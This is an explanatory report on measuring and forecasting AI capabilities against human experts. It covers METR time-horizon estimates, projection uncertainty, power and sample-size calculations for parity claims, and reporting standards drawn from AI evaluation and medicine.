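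About 15% of the tasks are public. Counting only the private tasks lowered Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

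Most of these alternatives stay within the published intervals, but nearly all of them lower the estimates for the strongest models, so they wouldn't cancel out as random errors would. One correction, counting people's failed attempts, raises the estimates instead. METR ignores these attempts, although they suggest that a task takes longer than the successful times imply. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them increases time horizons by 28% to 47%.

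In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. They also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

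### Why the slope is better known than the level

METR has long described its time-horizon figures for single models as imprecise, but argues that the slope of the long-run trend matters more and is much better known, because time horizons have grown from seconds to hours. METR isn't sure whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 0.5 or 3 seconds. Opus 4.5's time horizon, 81 months later, was 4 hours 49 minutes. That is 15.1 doublings from the lower figure, or one every 5.4 months, and 12.5 from the higher figure, or one every 6.5 months. The sixfold uncertainty about GPT-2 therefore changes the doubling time by only about a fifth.

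Errors that affect all the human times equally don't change the slope. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every time horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the true growth would be faster than measured.

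The estimated date depends on both the current time horizon and how fast it is growing. In its original paper, METR extrapolated the trend and expected the time horizon to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in 2030. The next table repeats the calculation starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If that model's time horizon was 12 hours, it would take 3.8 more doublings to reach 167 hours.

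| Time horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | Months to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 129 days | 16 |
| 12 hours | 104 or 158 days (the ends of the 95% interval) | 13 or 20 |
| 5.3 or 66 hours (the ends of the 95% interval) | 129 days | 21 or 6 |
| 12 hours | 196 days | 24 |

The central estimate is June 2027. The error in the level spreads that date over a 15-month range, about twice the range from the error in the recent doubling time. The last row uses the doubling time since 2019, which METR (2026) calculated in January. It gives a date eight months later than the recent trend does, which is outside the recent trend's interval. Even a well-measured long-run doubling time can therefore be the wrong one to use in a forecast.

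In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed over 100 hours, but doubted that METR could still measure the time horizon.

The speed of AI progress may be changing again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. A gap that would have taken a year to close at the old speed would take six months at twice the speed, or four to nine months across the interval. Outsiders will find this hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent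 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Over longer periods, the assumed shape of the trend matters more than any of these errors. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to the same results, and all fit about equally well. In one, the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, and in another, the doubling speeds up. The average dates these two give for reaching a time horizon of one month are 10 months apart. For 125 years, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming, the dates are 31 months apart. Another of the four shapes levels off and almost never reaches either horizon.

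Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also require different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Among longer tasks, difficulty could level off again or rise steeply.

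The date applies only to tasks similar to those used to estimate it. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, which corresponds to a delay of about two years at the recent doubling time.

### ForecastBench's projected dates

Bastani and colleagues published these projections for ForecastBench in October 2025:

| Questions | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
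| All | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| Generated from data series | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 |
| Taken from forecasting platforms | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the central date for all questions. That is a good result for a simple straight line, but it was an easy test of the interval, because any announcement in 2026 or 2027 would have fallen inside it. The interval was still narrow enough to be useful. Bastani and colleagues compared it with the views of commentators Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two.

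The projection and the announcement also use different standards. The projected date is when the trend line reaches the superforecasters' score. A model becomes statistically indistinguishable from them earlier, once the gap is less than about two standard errors. With the standard error of 0.005 assumed above, this would happen about seven months before the gap closed. The full assessment of ForecastBench below covers whether the July results show more than statistical indistinguishability.

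The projected date for each kind of question is earlier than the date for all questions together, probably because different models led on each kind. OpenAI's o3 was best on data series and GPT-4.5 was best on questions from forecasting platforms, but a single model must do well on both to reach expert level overall.

The projected date for questions from forecasting platforms has the widest interval, which starts seven months before the projections came out. The trend behind it is hard to interpret because several models copied the platform forecasts given in their prompts. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts. Withholding the forecasts more than doubled the estimated rate of improvement, from 0.015 to 0.036 a year.

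Error in the human score also makes the projected date uncertain, and testing more models can't remove it. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and shared no questions with GPT-4.5, so comparing them depends on models that came in between. If models improve by 0.016 a year, an error of 0.001 in the superforecasters' score moves the projected date by about three weeks.

### Levels of human expertise on the Epoch scale

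The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to estimate when AI reaches several different levels of human expertise. It used the statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which is closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index and places AI models and benchmarks on one scale. The lab added groups of people as if they were AI models, using human scores from earlier studies.

| Group | Position on the scale | Human scores in the main analysis |
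|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 3 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 |

OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81, just above the domain experts. The lab extended the trend of the best models and projected that AI would reach the level of top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

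Ten months is a narrow interval for a target that rests on two scores, both 90%. A top player earned one on a test called GeoBench, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad earned the other on a mathematics test. The medallist's score was for the whole test, but the lab applied it to the hardest level alone. The medallist would probably have scored lower on only the hardest problems, which would lower the target and bring the date forward.

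The other groups have similar problems. One of the experts' three scores, on MMLU, is an estimate by the benchmark's developers. One of the committee's two scores is the generous FrontierMath figure that counts a problem as solved if any team solved it.

The formula at the start of this section shows how much such errors matter. To go from GPT-5's 2.81 in August 2025 to 4.53 in October 2027, the best models must gain about 0.8 a year. If the top performers' true position differed by 0.43, the distance between a single expert and a committee, the date would move by more than six months, far enough to fall outside the interval.

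The rate of improvement is also uncertain. The original Rosetta Stone study estimated a gain of about 0.55 a year, and at that rate AI would reach 4.53 only in September 2028. The two scales may not match exactly, because the lab added human scores and left out eight of the 38 benchmarks.

The ranking was sensible only without those eight tests, which mostly measure common sense. People find such tests easy, but earlier AI models found them hard. With all 38 tests, the average human ranked above the domain experts, because the average humans had taken many of the common-sense tests and the experts had mostly taken difficult scientific ones.

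## How many questions and experts a claim needs

The projected date for AI to match top human performers rested on two human scores, which is too few. Testers can calculate beforehand how many scores they need. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks developers to justify their sample size and to give the smallest difference their test could detect.

The calculation uses power, the probability that a test will support a claim if the claim is true. Testers usually aim for 80% or 90%.

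### The formula

To show that an AI system is not worse than experts by more than a margin, when both answer the same questions, the number of questions is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × V / (m + d)²

| Term | Meaning | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| m | Equivalence margin | What matters to users, fixed beforehand |
| d | True difference, AI minus experts | Usually assumed to be zero |
| V | Variance of the difference on one question | A pilot study or earlier results |
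| z_α | Multiplier for the accepted risk of a false claim | 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test |
| z_β | Multiplier for power | 0.842 for 80%, 1.282 for 90% |

The claim succeeds if the observed difference is at least z_α standard errors above −m. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference, d, must be another z_β = 0.842 standard errors higher. The distance from −m to d is m + d, so m + d must equal z_α + z_β standard errors. Since the standard error is √(V/n), solving for n gives the formula.

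*Practical guide to sample size calculations* (Flight and Julious, 2016) describes the stricter convention in drug trials, a 2.5% risk of a false claim, and uses 90% power in its examples. Those choices raise (z_α + z_β)² from 6.2 to 10.5, so a test needs 70% more questions.

*Superiority and non-inferiority* gives the usual assumption for d, which is that the AI and the experts are equally good. The number of questions needed is sensitive to this assumption. If the margin is 5 points and the AI is really 1 point behind, m + d is only 4 and the test needs 56% more questions than if the two were equal. If the AI is 1 point ahead, it needs 31% fewer. A tester who assumes a lead because earlier studies reported one may be wrong. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) looked at human evaluations of language systems from a 2019 conference and found a slight tendency for smaller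 studies to report larger differences, which can be a sign that unfavourable results went unpublished.

V is easiest to interpret when every answer is either right or wrong. If the model and the expert are equally accurate, V is then the share of questions that only one of them gets right. For the invented model and expert, that share was 36 of 200, or 0.18.

An estimate of V can go out of date. On Metaculus, the standard deviation for one question fell by more than half between mid-2025 and spring 2026, so a plan based on the older figure would have required more than five times as many questions as one based on the newer figure.

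### Questions needed against a fixed human score

The next table assumes a V of 0.2, a one-sided 5% test, 80% power, independent questions and an AI system exactly as good as the experts. It treats the experts as fixed, so the claim covers only the people tested. The table also works for comparing a system that scores 72% with a published human score treated as exact, because the variance of a single answer from that system is also about 0.2.

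| Margin | Not worse | Equivalent | Not worse, corrected for 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 124 | 172 | 267 |
| 5 points | 495 | 686 | 1,066 |
| 2 points | 3,092 | 4,282 | 6,657 |

Showing equivalence takes more questions because chance error in either direction can make the test fail. The formula splits the 20% risk of failure equally between the two directions, which raises z_β to 1.282. The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, with a z_α of 2.81.

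Correcting for multiple comparisons can also increase the number of respondents that real leaderboards need. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of AI models that stand in for survey respondents, had 100 respondents per comparison. With that sample, the smallest detectable difference between two models chosen in advance was 0.28 standard deviations. After correction for all 666 pairs on a 37-model leaderboard, it rose to 0.48, and detecting a difference of 0.28 would take about three times as many respondents.

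The formula can also be solved for the smallest margin that a given number of questions can support. With the same assumptions, GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are enough for a margin of about 8 points. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions.

If the questions come in groups, the tester multiplies the required number of questions by the design effect, as *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* does for patients treated at the same clinic. In the earlier example with five questions per passage, the design effect was 2.14, so a 5-point margin would take about 1,060 questions instead of 495.

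### When the experts vary

A claim about experts in general also needs enough experts, however long the test is. For a 5-point margin and 80% power, the standard error of the difference can be at most 5/2.49, or 2.01 points. If experts' true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, testing ten experts gives a standard error of at least 8/√10, or 2.53 points, so the power would be at most 63% even with unlimited questions.

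The smallest possible number of experts is

(2.49 × 8 / 5)² = 15.8

which rounds up to 16. The table shows how many questions each panel would have to answer.

| Experts | Questions for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 16 | About 46,000 |
| 20 | 2,371 |
| 32 | 979 |
| 50 | 724 |
| 100 | 588 |

Sixteen experts is a theoretical minimum, since a panel that small would need an impractically long test. Using around 32 experts and 1,000 questions is much more practical. Beyond 50 experts, adding more only slightly reduces the number of questions needed.

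These figures assume that the experts are a random sample of their profession, that they all answer every question, and that the tester chose the AI system in advance. They also assume that V is 0.2 for every panel, although averaging more experts' answers would lower it a little, and that the 8-point spread is known. If the tester has to estimate the spread from the same small panel, the cut-off comes from the t-distribution and the minimum rises to about 18.

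The minimum number of experts is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a 2-point margin requires at least 99. A 5-point claim requires at least 35 when corrected for 20 models. With only ten experts, the smallest margin a tester can support is 6.3 points.

### Examples from radiology

Radiologists plan studies in much the same way. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) uses data on five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta with two kinds of MRI scan. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a radiologist rates a random patient with the condition as more suspicious than a random patient without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between the scans, a study would need six radiologists to read 170 cases each, or five to read 213 each. With three radiologists, even 2,000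 cases would not be enough.

Treating the five radiologists as fixed cuts the number of cases needed from 213 to 126, but the result then applies only to those five people. Hillis and Schartz recommend this narrower claim when a study has fewer than four readers.

They also calculate the numbers needed to test whether a new scan is worse by 0.03 or more, assuming it is really better by 0.02. These are the same as before, because the margin and the assumed lead again add up to 0.05.

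*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, the plan for a study of whether AI helps readers find fractures, used the same software. The plan called for 18 readers and 500 X-rays to give 85% power to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy. The inputs to the power calculation came from the team's earlier study of collapsed lungs, so the true power depends on whether readers vary about as much with fractures as they did with collapsed lungs.

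Power calculations are for planning a study. Once the results are in, the confidence interval shows which differences the data can rule out, and Hillis and Schartz cite the advice that a further power calculation adds nothing.

### Metaculus' spring contest

Metaculus' 99 shared questions in spring 2026 gave a 95% interval of 3.62 points either side of the estimate, or a standard deviation of about 18.15 points for one question. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either side would take

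(1.96 × 18.15 / 1)² ≈ 1,270 questions

or nearly 13 contests of that size. At three contests a year, this would take more than four years, and the bots at the end would have little in common with those at the start. A faster option is to have the professionals forecast all 297 questions, which would narrow the interval to about 2.1 points either side. But Metaculus would then have no separate questions for choosing its bot team.

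A test for "not worse" is less demanding than such a narrow interval. If the two teams are equally good, 80% power takes 82 questions with a margin of 5 points and 227 with a margin of 3. The contest therefore had enough questions for the 5-point margin but less than half the number needed for the 3-point margin. If the bots are really 1.25 points behind, as the spring estimate suggests, a 3-point margin would take about 665 questions. These figures apply only to this particular team of ten professionals.

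### Claims of near-perfect reliability

Some jobs require an AI system that almost never fails. If a system completes n independent tasks without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The rule works because a system with failure rate p completes all n tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So 300 tasks without a failure support a claim of at least 99% reliability. With one failure, the same claim would need about 475 tasks.

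*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30 patients and warns that seeing no side effects doesn't show that a drug has none. It also raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, which matters just as much for an AI system whose mistakes are hard to spot.

A system that is reliable enough can still fail this test. If its true success rate is 99.5%, it has a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true success rate of about 99.93%.

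METR estimates that measuring the task length at which models reach 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, the same number as the rule of three gives. Five bands would need 1,500 tasks, and the set METR examined in March 2026 had roughly 230. The tasks have to be diverse because a set of similar tasks could omit the kind the AI gets wrong. They also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated time horizon at 99% reliability would be zero.

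Comparing such a system with experts takes even more tasks. Suppose the AI and the experts each fail on 1% of tasks, and their failures are unrelated. V is then about 0.02, and it takes about 1,200 tasks to show that the AI's failure rate is less than 1 percentage point above the experts' rate, which here means less than double it.

### When experts are scarce

An expert's attempt cost $9,123 in the TasteVal study, so having 32 experts each attempt eight tasks would cost about $2.3 million. Testers can reduce this cost in several ways, but each weakens the claim or adds an assumption.

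Pairing, which gives the AI and the experts the same questions, needs the fewest questions. If both sides score about 70% on separate sets of questions, V is 0.42 and a 5-point margin takes about 1,040 questions per side, compared with 495 when they share questions and V is 0.2. But a later paired comparison of a new model with the same experts has to reuse the old questions, which may have leaked into the model's training data.

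Dividing the questions among the experts can save far more. If 32 experts all answer 979 questions, the tester pays for more than 31,000 answers. Suppose instead that each question goes to one randomly chosen expert, and that V rises to 0.3 because nobody averages the experts' answers. The test then needs about 1,470 questions, but each expert answers only about 46, which cuts the number of human answers by 95%. Hillis and Schartz describe a similar design for radiology, with fewer cases per reader but more in total. With only one answer per question, however, the tester can't see where experts disagree and is less likely to notice a faulty answer key. Random assignment also prevents specialists from choosing the questions in their own field. Giving some questions to several experts would at least show how often they disagree.

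Asking the AI each question several times is cheap but helps only up to a point. Miller splits V into three parts:

V = V(gap) + V(AI's answers)/K + V(experts' answers)/L

V(gap) is how much the difference between the two sides' chances of success varies from question to question. The AI gives K answers to each question and the experts give L. In Miller's example, which compares two models on 198 questions, having each model answer every question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to 7.5. If a human expert who answers each question once replaces one of the models, and the other model still answers ten times, the same formula gives about 11 points.

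Planned stopping rules save effort when the result becomes clear early. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) test models in batches, checking the results after each. On a leaderboard of 206 models that interpret images and text, they avoided 80% of the testing by stopping once the interval had narrowed to 2.5 points either side of the estimate. A tester can also stop when the whole interval lies within the equivalence margin, or when success has become unlikely.

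A test that can stop early needs a stricter cut-off. Arviv and colleagues use the statistician Stuart Pocock's method, which applies the same cut-off at every check. With five checks, a difference must reach 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, and a test with 80% power that never stops early has to be about 23% longer than one with a single check. The tester must fix the number of checks in advance, unlike with the confidence sequences described earlier. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that the questions must also come in random order, because a run of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

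*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient testing, reports that early stopping saves little testing when two models perform similarly. A test of whether an AI is "not worse" than experts has the same problem when the AI's true deficit is close to the allowed margin. Early stopping also can't reduce the minimum number of experts a claim needs.

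Another option is a shorter test of more informative questions. Ling and colleagues report that on benchmarks such as MMLU, fewer than 20% of the questions can give nearly the same results as the full test. Many methods choose these questions based on how earlier models answered. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested such methods by using weaker models' answers to choose the questions and then evaluating the strongest 30% of models. All but one of the methods did worse than averaging scores on a random sample of questions, and the exception did poorly when the new models resembled the old ones. Random questions are therefore safer for parity claims, which are mostly about the newest and strongest models. Earlier models' answers also reveal little about which questions best represent human performance.

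Choosing harder questions changes the meaning of the margin. Suppose half the questions on a test are so easy that both sides always get them right. Dropping them loses no information about the gap between the two sides, but doubles the gap in percentage points. A 5-point margin on the full test is therefore equivalent to a 10-point margin on the harder half, and the tester needs about 250 hard questions instead of 495 mixed ones. Keeping the 5-point margin would require about 990 hard questions. Scores on hard questions alone would also no longer describe ordinary work, which includes easy questions.

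When grading is the main expense, an AI grader can mark every answer while experts mark a random sample. The tester then uses the experts' marks to correct the AI grader's average score. Ling and colleagues describe several such methods. A smaller sample makes the correction less precise, and these methods don't reduce the number of experts who must take the test.

Human results from earlier studies cost almost nothing to reuse, but they may not be comparable. In drug trials, Flight and Julious use the term "constancy assumption" for the requirement that the older treatment work as well in the new trial as it did in the original one. For AI tests, experts would have to perform as well now as they did in the earlier study, with the same time limits and tools. This is a strong assumption, because the scores of the two groups of experts on GPQA Diamond differed by more than 11 points.

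Suppose a tester pools three studies with 12 experts each, and differences in recruitment and working conditions shift each study's average by about 3 points. The standard error is 1.3 points from the 36 experts and 1.7 from the differences between studies, which combine to 2.2. That is above the limit of 2.01 for a 5-point margin, even before counting error from the questions. The tester would do better with 18 new experts working under the conditions named in the claim.

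## What to report, and which wording the evidence allows

Readers can check a parity claim only with the figures the tester publishes. Researchers and government agencies have recently written standards for what AI test reports should contain, and medicine has much older reporting standards.

### Standards for AI tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. For each item it sets a minimum and a stricter level called full credit.

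| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Number and qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Experts' score | A suitable summary, such as the mean | A measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Experts' conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Incentives, and time actually spent |
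| Model's score | A suitable summary with a measure of uncertainty | Number of runs |

A developer can therefore meet the minimum by reporting an interval for the model's score but none for the experts'. This is not enough to support a claim of parity. As the standard explains, readers need both intervals to tell whether a gap is due to chance, and the experts' score is usually the less certain of the two.

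Even a published interval can mislead if the developer doesn't explain what it covers. The standard includes sample text about an invented model, Apex 2.7, which averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The runs have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so two standard errors of their average are 2 × 8.2 / √10, or 5.2 points, which is the distance from the average to each end of the interval. The interval therefore covers only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

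In *New Report* (February 2026), NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST wants evaluators to state which one they mean. The interval for Apex 2.7 is for benchmark accuracy, so it supports conclusions only about the questions in that test.

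NIST released a broader set of voluntary practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as a draft for public comment. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the test covers. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question.

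Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should also report how results vary between runs. Two systems can have the same score even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. An employer could have a person do the tasks that the first system fails, but would have to check all of the second system's work.

None of this guidance covers comparisons with people in much detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which ten governments and government bodies support, advises that human baselines should be "statistically robust". But it leaves out the two hardest parts of a parity claim, which are how to interpret results and how to assess whether AI can do specialised work at a professional level.

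### Rules from medicine

The CONSORT reporting rules for randomised trials have an extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials. According to *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, researchers following the extension should report the margin and how they chose it, how they calculated the sample size, and whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided.

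The choice between a 90% and a 95% interval can change the conclusion. In Metaculus' spring 2026 contest, the lower end of the interval for the bots' score was −4.3 at the 90% level and −4.87 at the 95% level. With a margin of 4.5 points, the bots would count as "not worse" only if the 90% interval were used.

Trial reports that follow the extension should also state how closely the patients, treatments and outcomes match those in the earlier trial that showed the older treatment to be effective. Similarly, an AI developer who reuses a published human baseline should report how closely the new evaluation matches the one that produced the baseline.

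The equivalent rules for studies of diagnostic tests are STARD. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, the 2015 version covers the definitions of the test and of the reference standard used to judge whether its result was right, the timing of both, and the flow of patients through the study. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* sets out the plan for an AI version, STARD-AI, and notes that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic AI without reporting rules designed for AI.

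Experts can drop out of a human baseline study, just as patients can drop out of a clinical one. Suppose 16 experts start a long test. The 12 who finish average 74%, and the four who give up would have averaged 58%. The average for all 16 is 70%, so reporting only the 12 who finished sets the baseline four points too high. This makes the AI look worse, but dropout could just as easily make the AI look better if the best experts are the busiest and leave first.

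Reporting rules don't guarantee good reports. Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials*, checked 209 trial reports against the CONSORT extension. Half did not describe how the researchers had randomly assigned patients to treatments, one of the most basic details of a randomised trial.

### What AI developers leave out

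Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the developer got the best performance out of the model, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

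All three reports included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. Readers could not tell from any one report whether the gap between model and experts was due to chance.

When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original report had left out this comparison, which is important for readers worried about misuse. However, the virology comparison was unfair to the experts, because they had to find every correct answer while the model had to pick only one.

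Scores differ greatly between those formats. On the easier one, which OpenAI used for o3, both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. On the harder one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A report that doesn't name the format can hide a real improvement as well as exaggerate one.

The three developers could not have followed the standard because it did not exist when they published their reports. Reed and colleagues also chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so other developers probably left out more.

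In 2026, *Evaluation Cards* made a broader check of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models against its own checklist. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, and that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In 51.9% of cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold, which is at least as large as many claimed leads over experts.

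The audit collected its data automatically from existing databases, so some details it counts as missing may be available elsewhere. The disagreements between organisations are harder to explain this way.

### What a parity claim should state

These standards and the sources of error described so far suggest a short list. A parity claim should state:

1. the equivalence margin, the reason for it, and when the tester fixed it;
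2. which experts and which tasks the claim covers, and how the tester sampled both;
3. the difference between the AI and the experts on the same questions, with an interval and an explanation of what it covers;
4. how many models, variants and benchmarks the developer tried, including unpublished ones;
5. the time, tools, attempts and incentives or computing budget on each side;
6. when the experts took the test;
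7. the results for each question, separately for each expert and each run.

The date matters because experts' tools improve and old questions may leak. Developers often keep test questions private to prevent leaks, but they can still publish the results for each question. Without seeing the questions, readers can calculate a paired difference and a clustered standard error from a table that gives each question's ID number, a label for its group of related questions, and the score of every expert and model on it.

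The list is fairly realistic, since Metaculus' spring 2026 results cover most of it, including the paired difference with an interval and a link to the data. The main omission is a margin, which anyone claiming parity from those results would have to justify.

### Which wording fits which result

The next table gives the minimum result needed to support each of five common phrases. The intervals are for the difference in points between the AI system's score and the experts' (AI minus experts), and the margin is 5.

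| Wording | Minimum result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Not distinguished from experts" | The 95% interval includes zero, and the report gives the interval | −8 to 6 |
| "No worse than experts, within 5 points" | The lower end of the 90% interval is above −5 | −4 to 9 |
| "Equivalent to experts, within 5 points" | The whole 90% interval is between −5 and 5 | −4 to 3 |
| "Better than experts" | The lower end of the 95% interval is above zero | 1 to 9 |
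| "Ranked first" | The system is significantly better than every competitor after correction for all pairs in the table | Rank interval of 1st to 1st |

If someone picked the system because it had the highest score, the intervals in the first four rows also need a correction for the number of systems tried. If the top-scoring system has a rank interval from 1st to 6th, a report can say that it had the highest score on the test, but "ranked first" suggests more than the data show. First place among AI systems is not evidence of parity with experts unless the experts are in the same table.

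"Not distinguished" is the weakest of these phrases and the easiest to misread, so writers should always add the interval. "The test did not distinguish the AI from experts, and it could be up to 8 points worse" is much harder to mistake for a finding of equality. Terms such as "expert-level" and "human-level" don't match any row until the writer says which result they refer to.

The nouns in a claim need as much care as the verbs because they determine which people and questions the claim covers. "The model scored higher than these ten experts on these 200 questions" describes the observed result and needs no interval. "Better than experts at science questions" also covers experts and questions that the tester didn't sample, so its interval has to include the uncertainty from sampling both.

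In the invented example, the best of 20 models scored 6 points above the average of ten experts. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 models, the 95% interval runs from −5.9 to 17.9. An accurate sentence would be: "The best of 20 models scored 6 points above the average of ten experts, but the true difference could be anywhere from 6 points in the experts' favor to 18 points in the model's." The strongest headline the evidence allows is "not distinguished from experts".

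### Who has to prove what

A company that sells an AI system as a replacement for experts should have to show that the system is no worse than they are. The company profits from the claim and controls the test, and its customers are harmed if the claim is false. If the company has to prove its claim, a small or careless test makes that harder, so the company has a reason to pay for a better one.

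Safety rules may require evidence that a model is worse than human experts. Some developers have promised extra precautions once a model reaches a dangerous level of skill, and Reed and colleagues describe performance below that of human experts as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. A developer who wants to skip the precautions should have to show that the model is below this threshold, which requires the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference (model minus experts) to be below zero. A finding that the model was not significantly better than the experts isn't enough.

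The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* provides an example. A panel of 15 experts averages 62% (95% interval 51.7% to 72.3%), and Apex 2.7 takes the test in three set-ups. The calculations in the table assume that the expert and model scores are independent. Those in the last column also assume that all true differences were equally likely beforehand.

| Set-up | Apex 2.7's score | Difference from experts | Upper end of 90% interval | Probability that it is at or above the experts' level |
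|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | −14.7 | −5.0 | 0.6% |
| Better supporting software | 52.6% | −9.4 | 0.1 | 5% |
| The same, with more computing and the best of five answers | 63.7% | 1.7 | 11.2 | 62% |

The developer could show that the model was below expert level in the standard set-up, but not in the other two. Someone trying to misuse the model would not limit themselves to the standard set-up, so the conclusion should be based on the strongest one. Its score is a generous estimate of what a real user could achieve, because it counts the best of five answers to each question and the user may not be able to tell which is best. A generous estimate is appropriate when the aim is to rule out a danger.

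A developer who shows that every set-up is below the threshold does not need to correct for the number of set-ups. The claim is false only if at least one set-up is really at or above the threshold, and that set-up has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly shown to be below it. The developer has to report every set-up, because leaving out the strongest could hide one that reaches the threshold.

A company that wants to claim parity has an incentive to compare its model with tired, underpaid or badly equipped experts, so readers should look hardest at the conditions the experts worked under. When a developer wants to stay below a safety threshold, they should look hardest at the model's set-up, because the developer has an incentive to test it half-heartedly.

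When a result is inconclusive, a report should not claim either that AI has matched experts or that it still trails them. With a margin of 3 points, Metaculus' spring contest did not establish whether the bots were no worse than the professionals or still behind. A developer with such a result could not advertise parity, nor could it skip precautions on the grounds that experts still lead.

A common worry is that strict standards delay warnings. Recruiting 32 experts can take months, and by then the model may be in wide use or a stronger one may have replaced it. The delay can be even longer for dangerous subjects. In one example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, export rules would add 6 to 12 months before experts could take the test.

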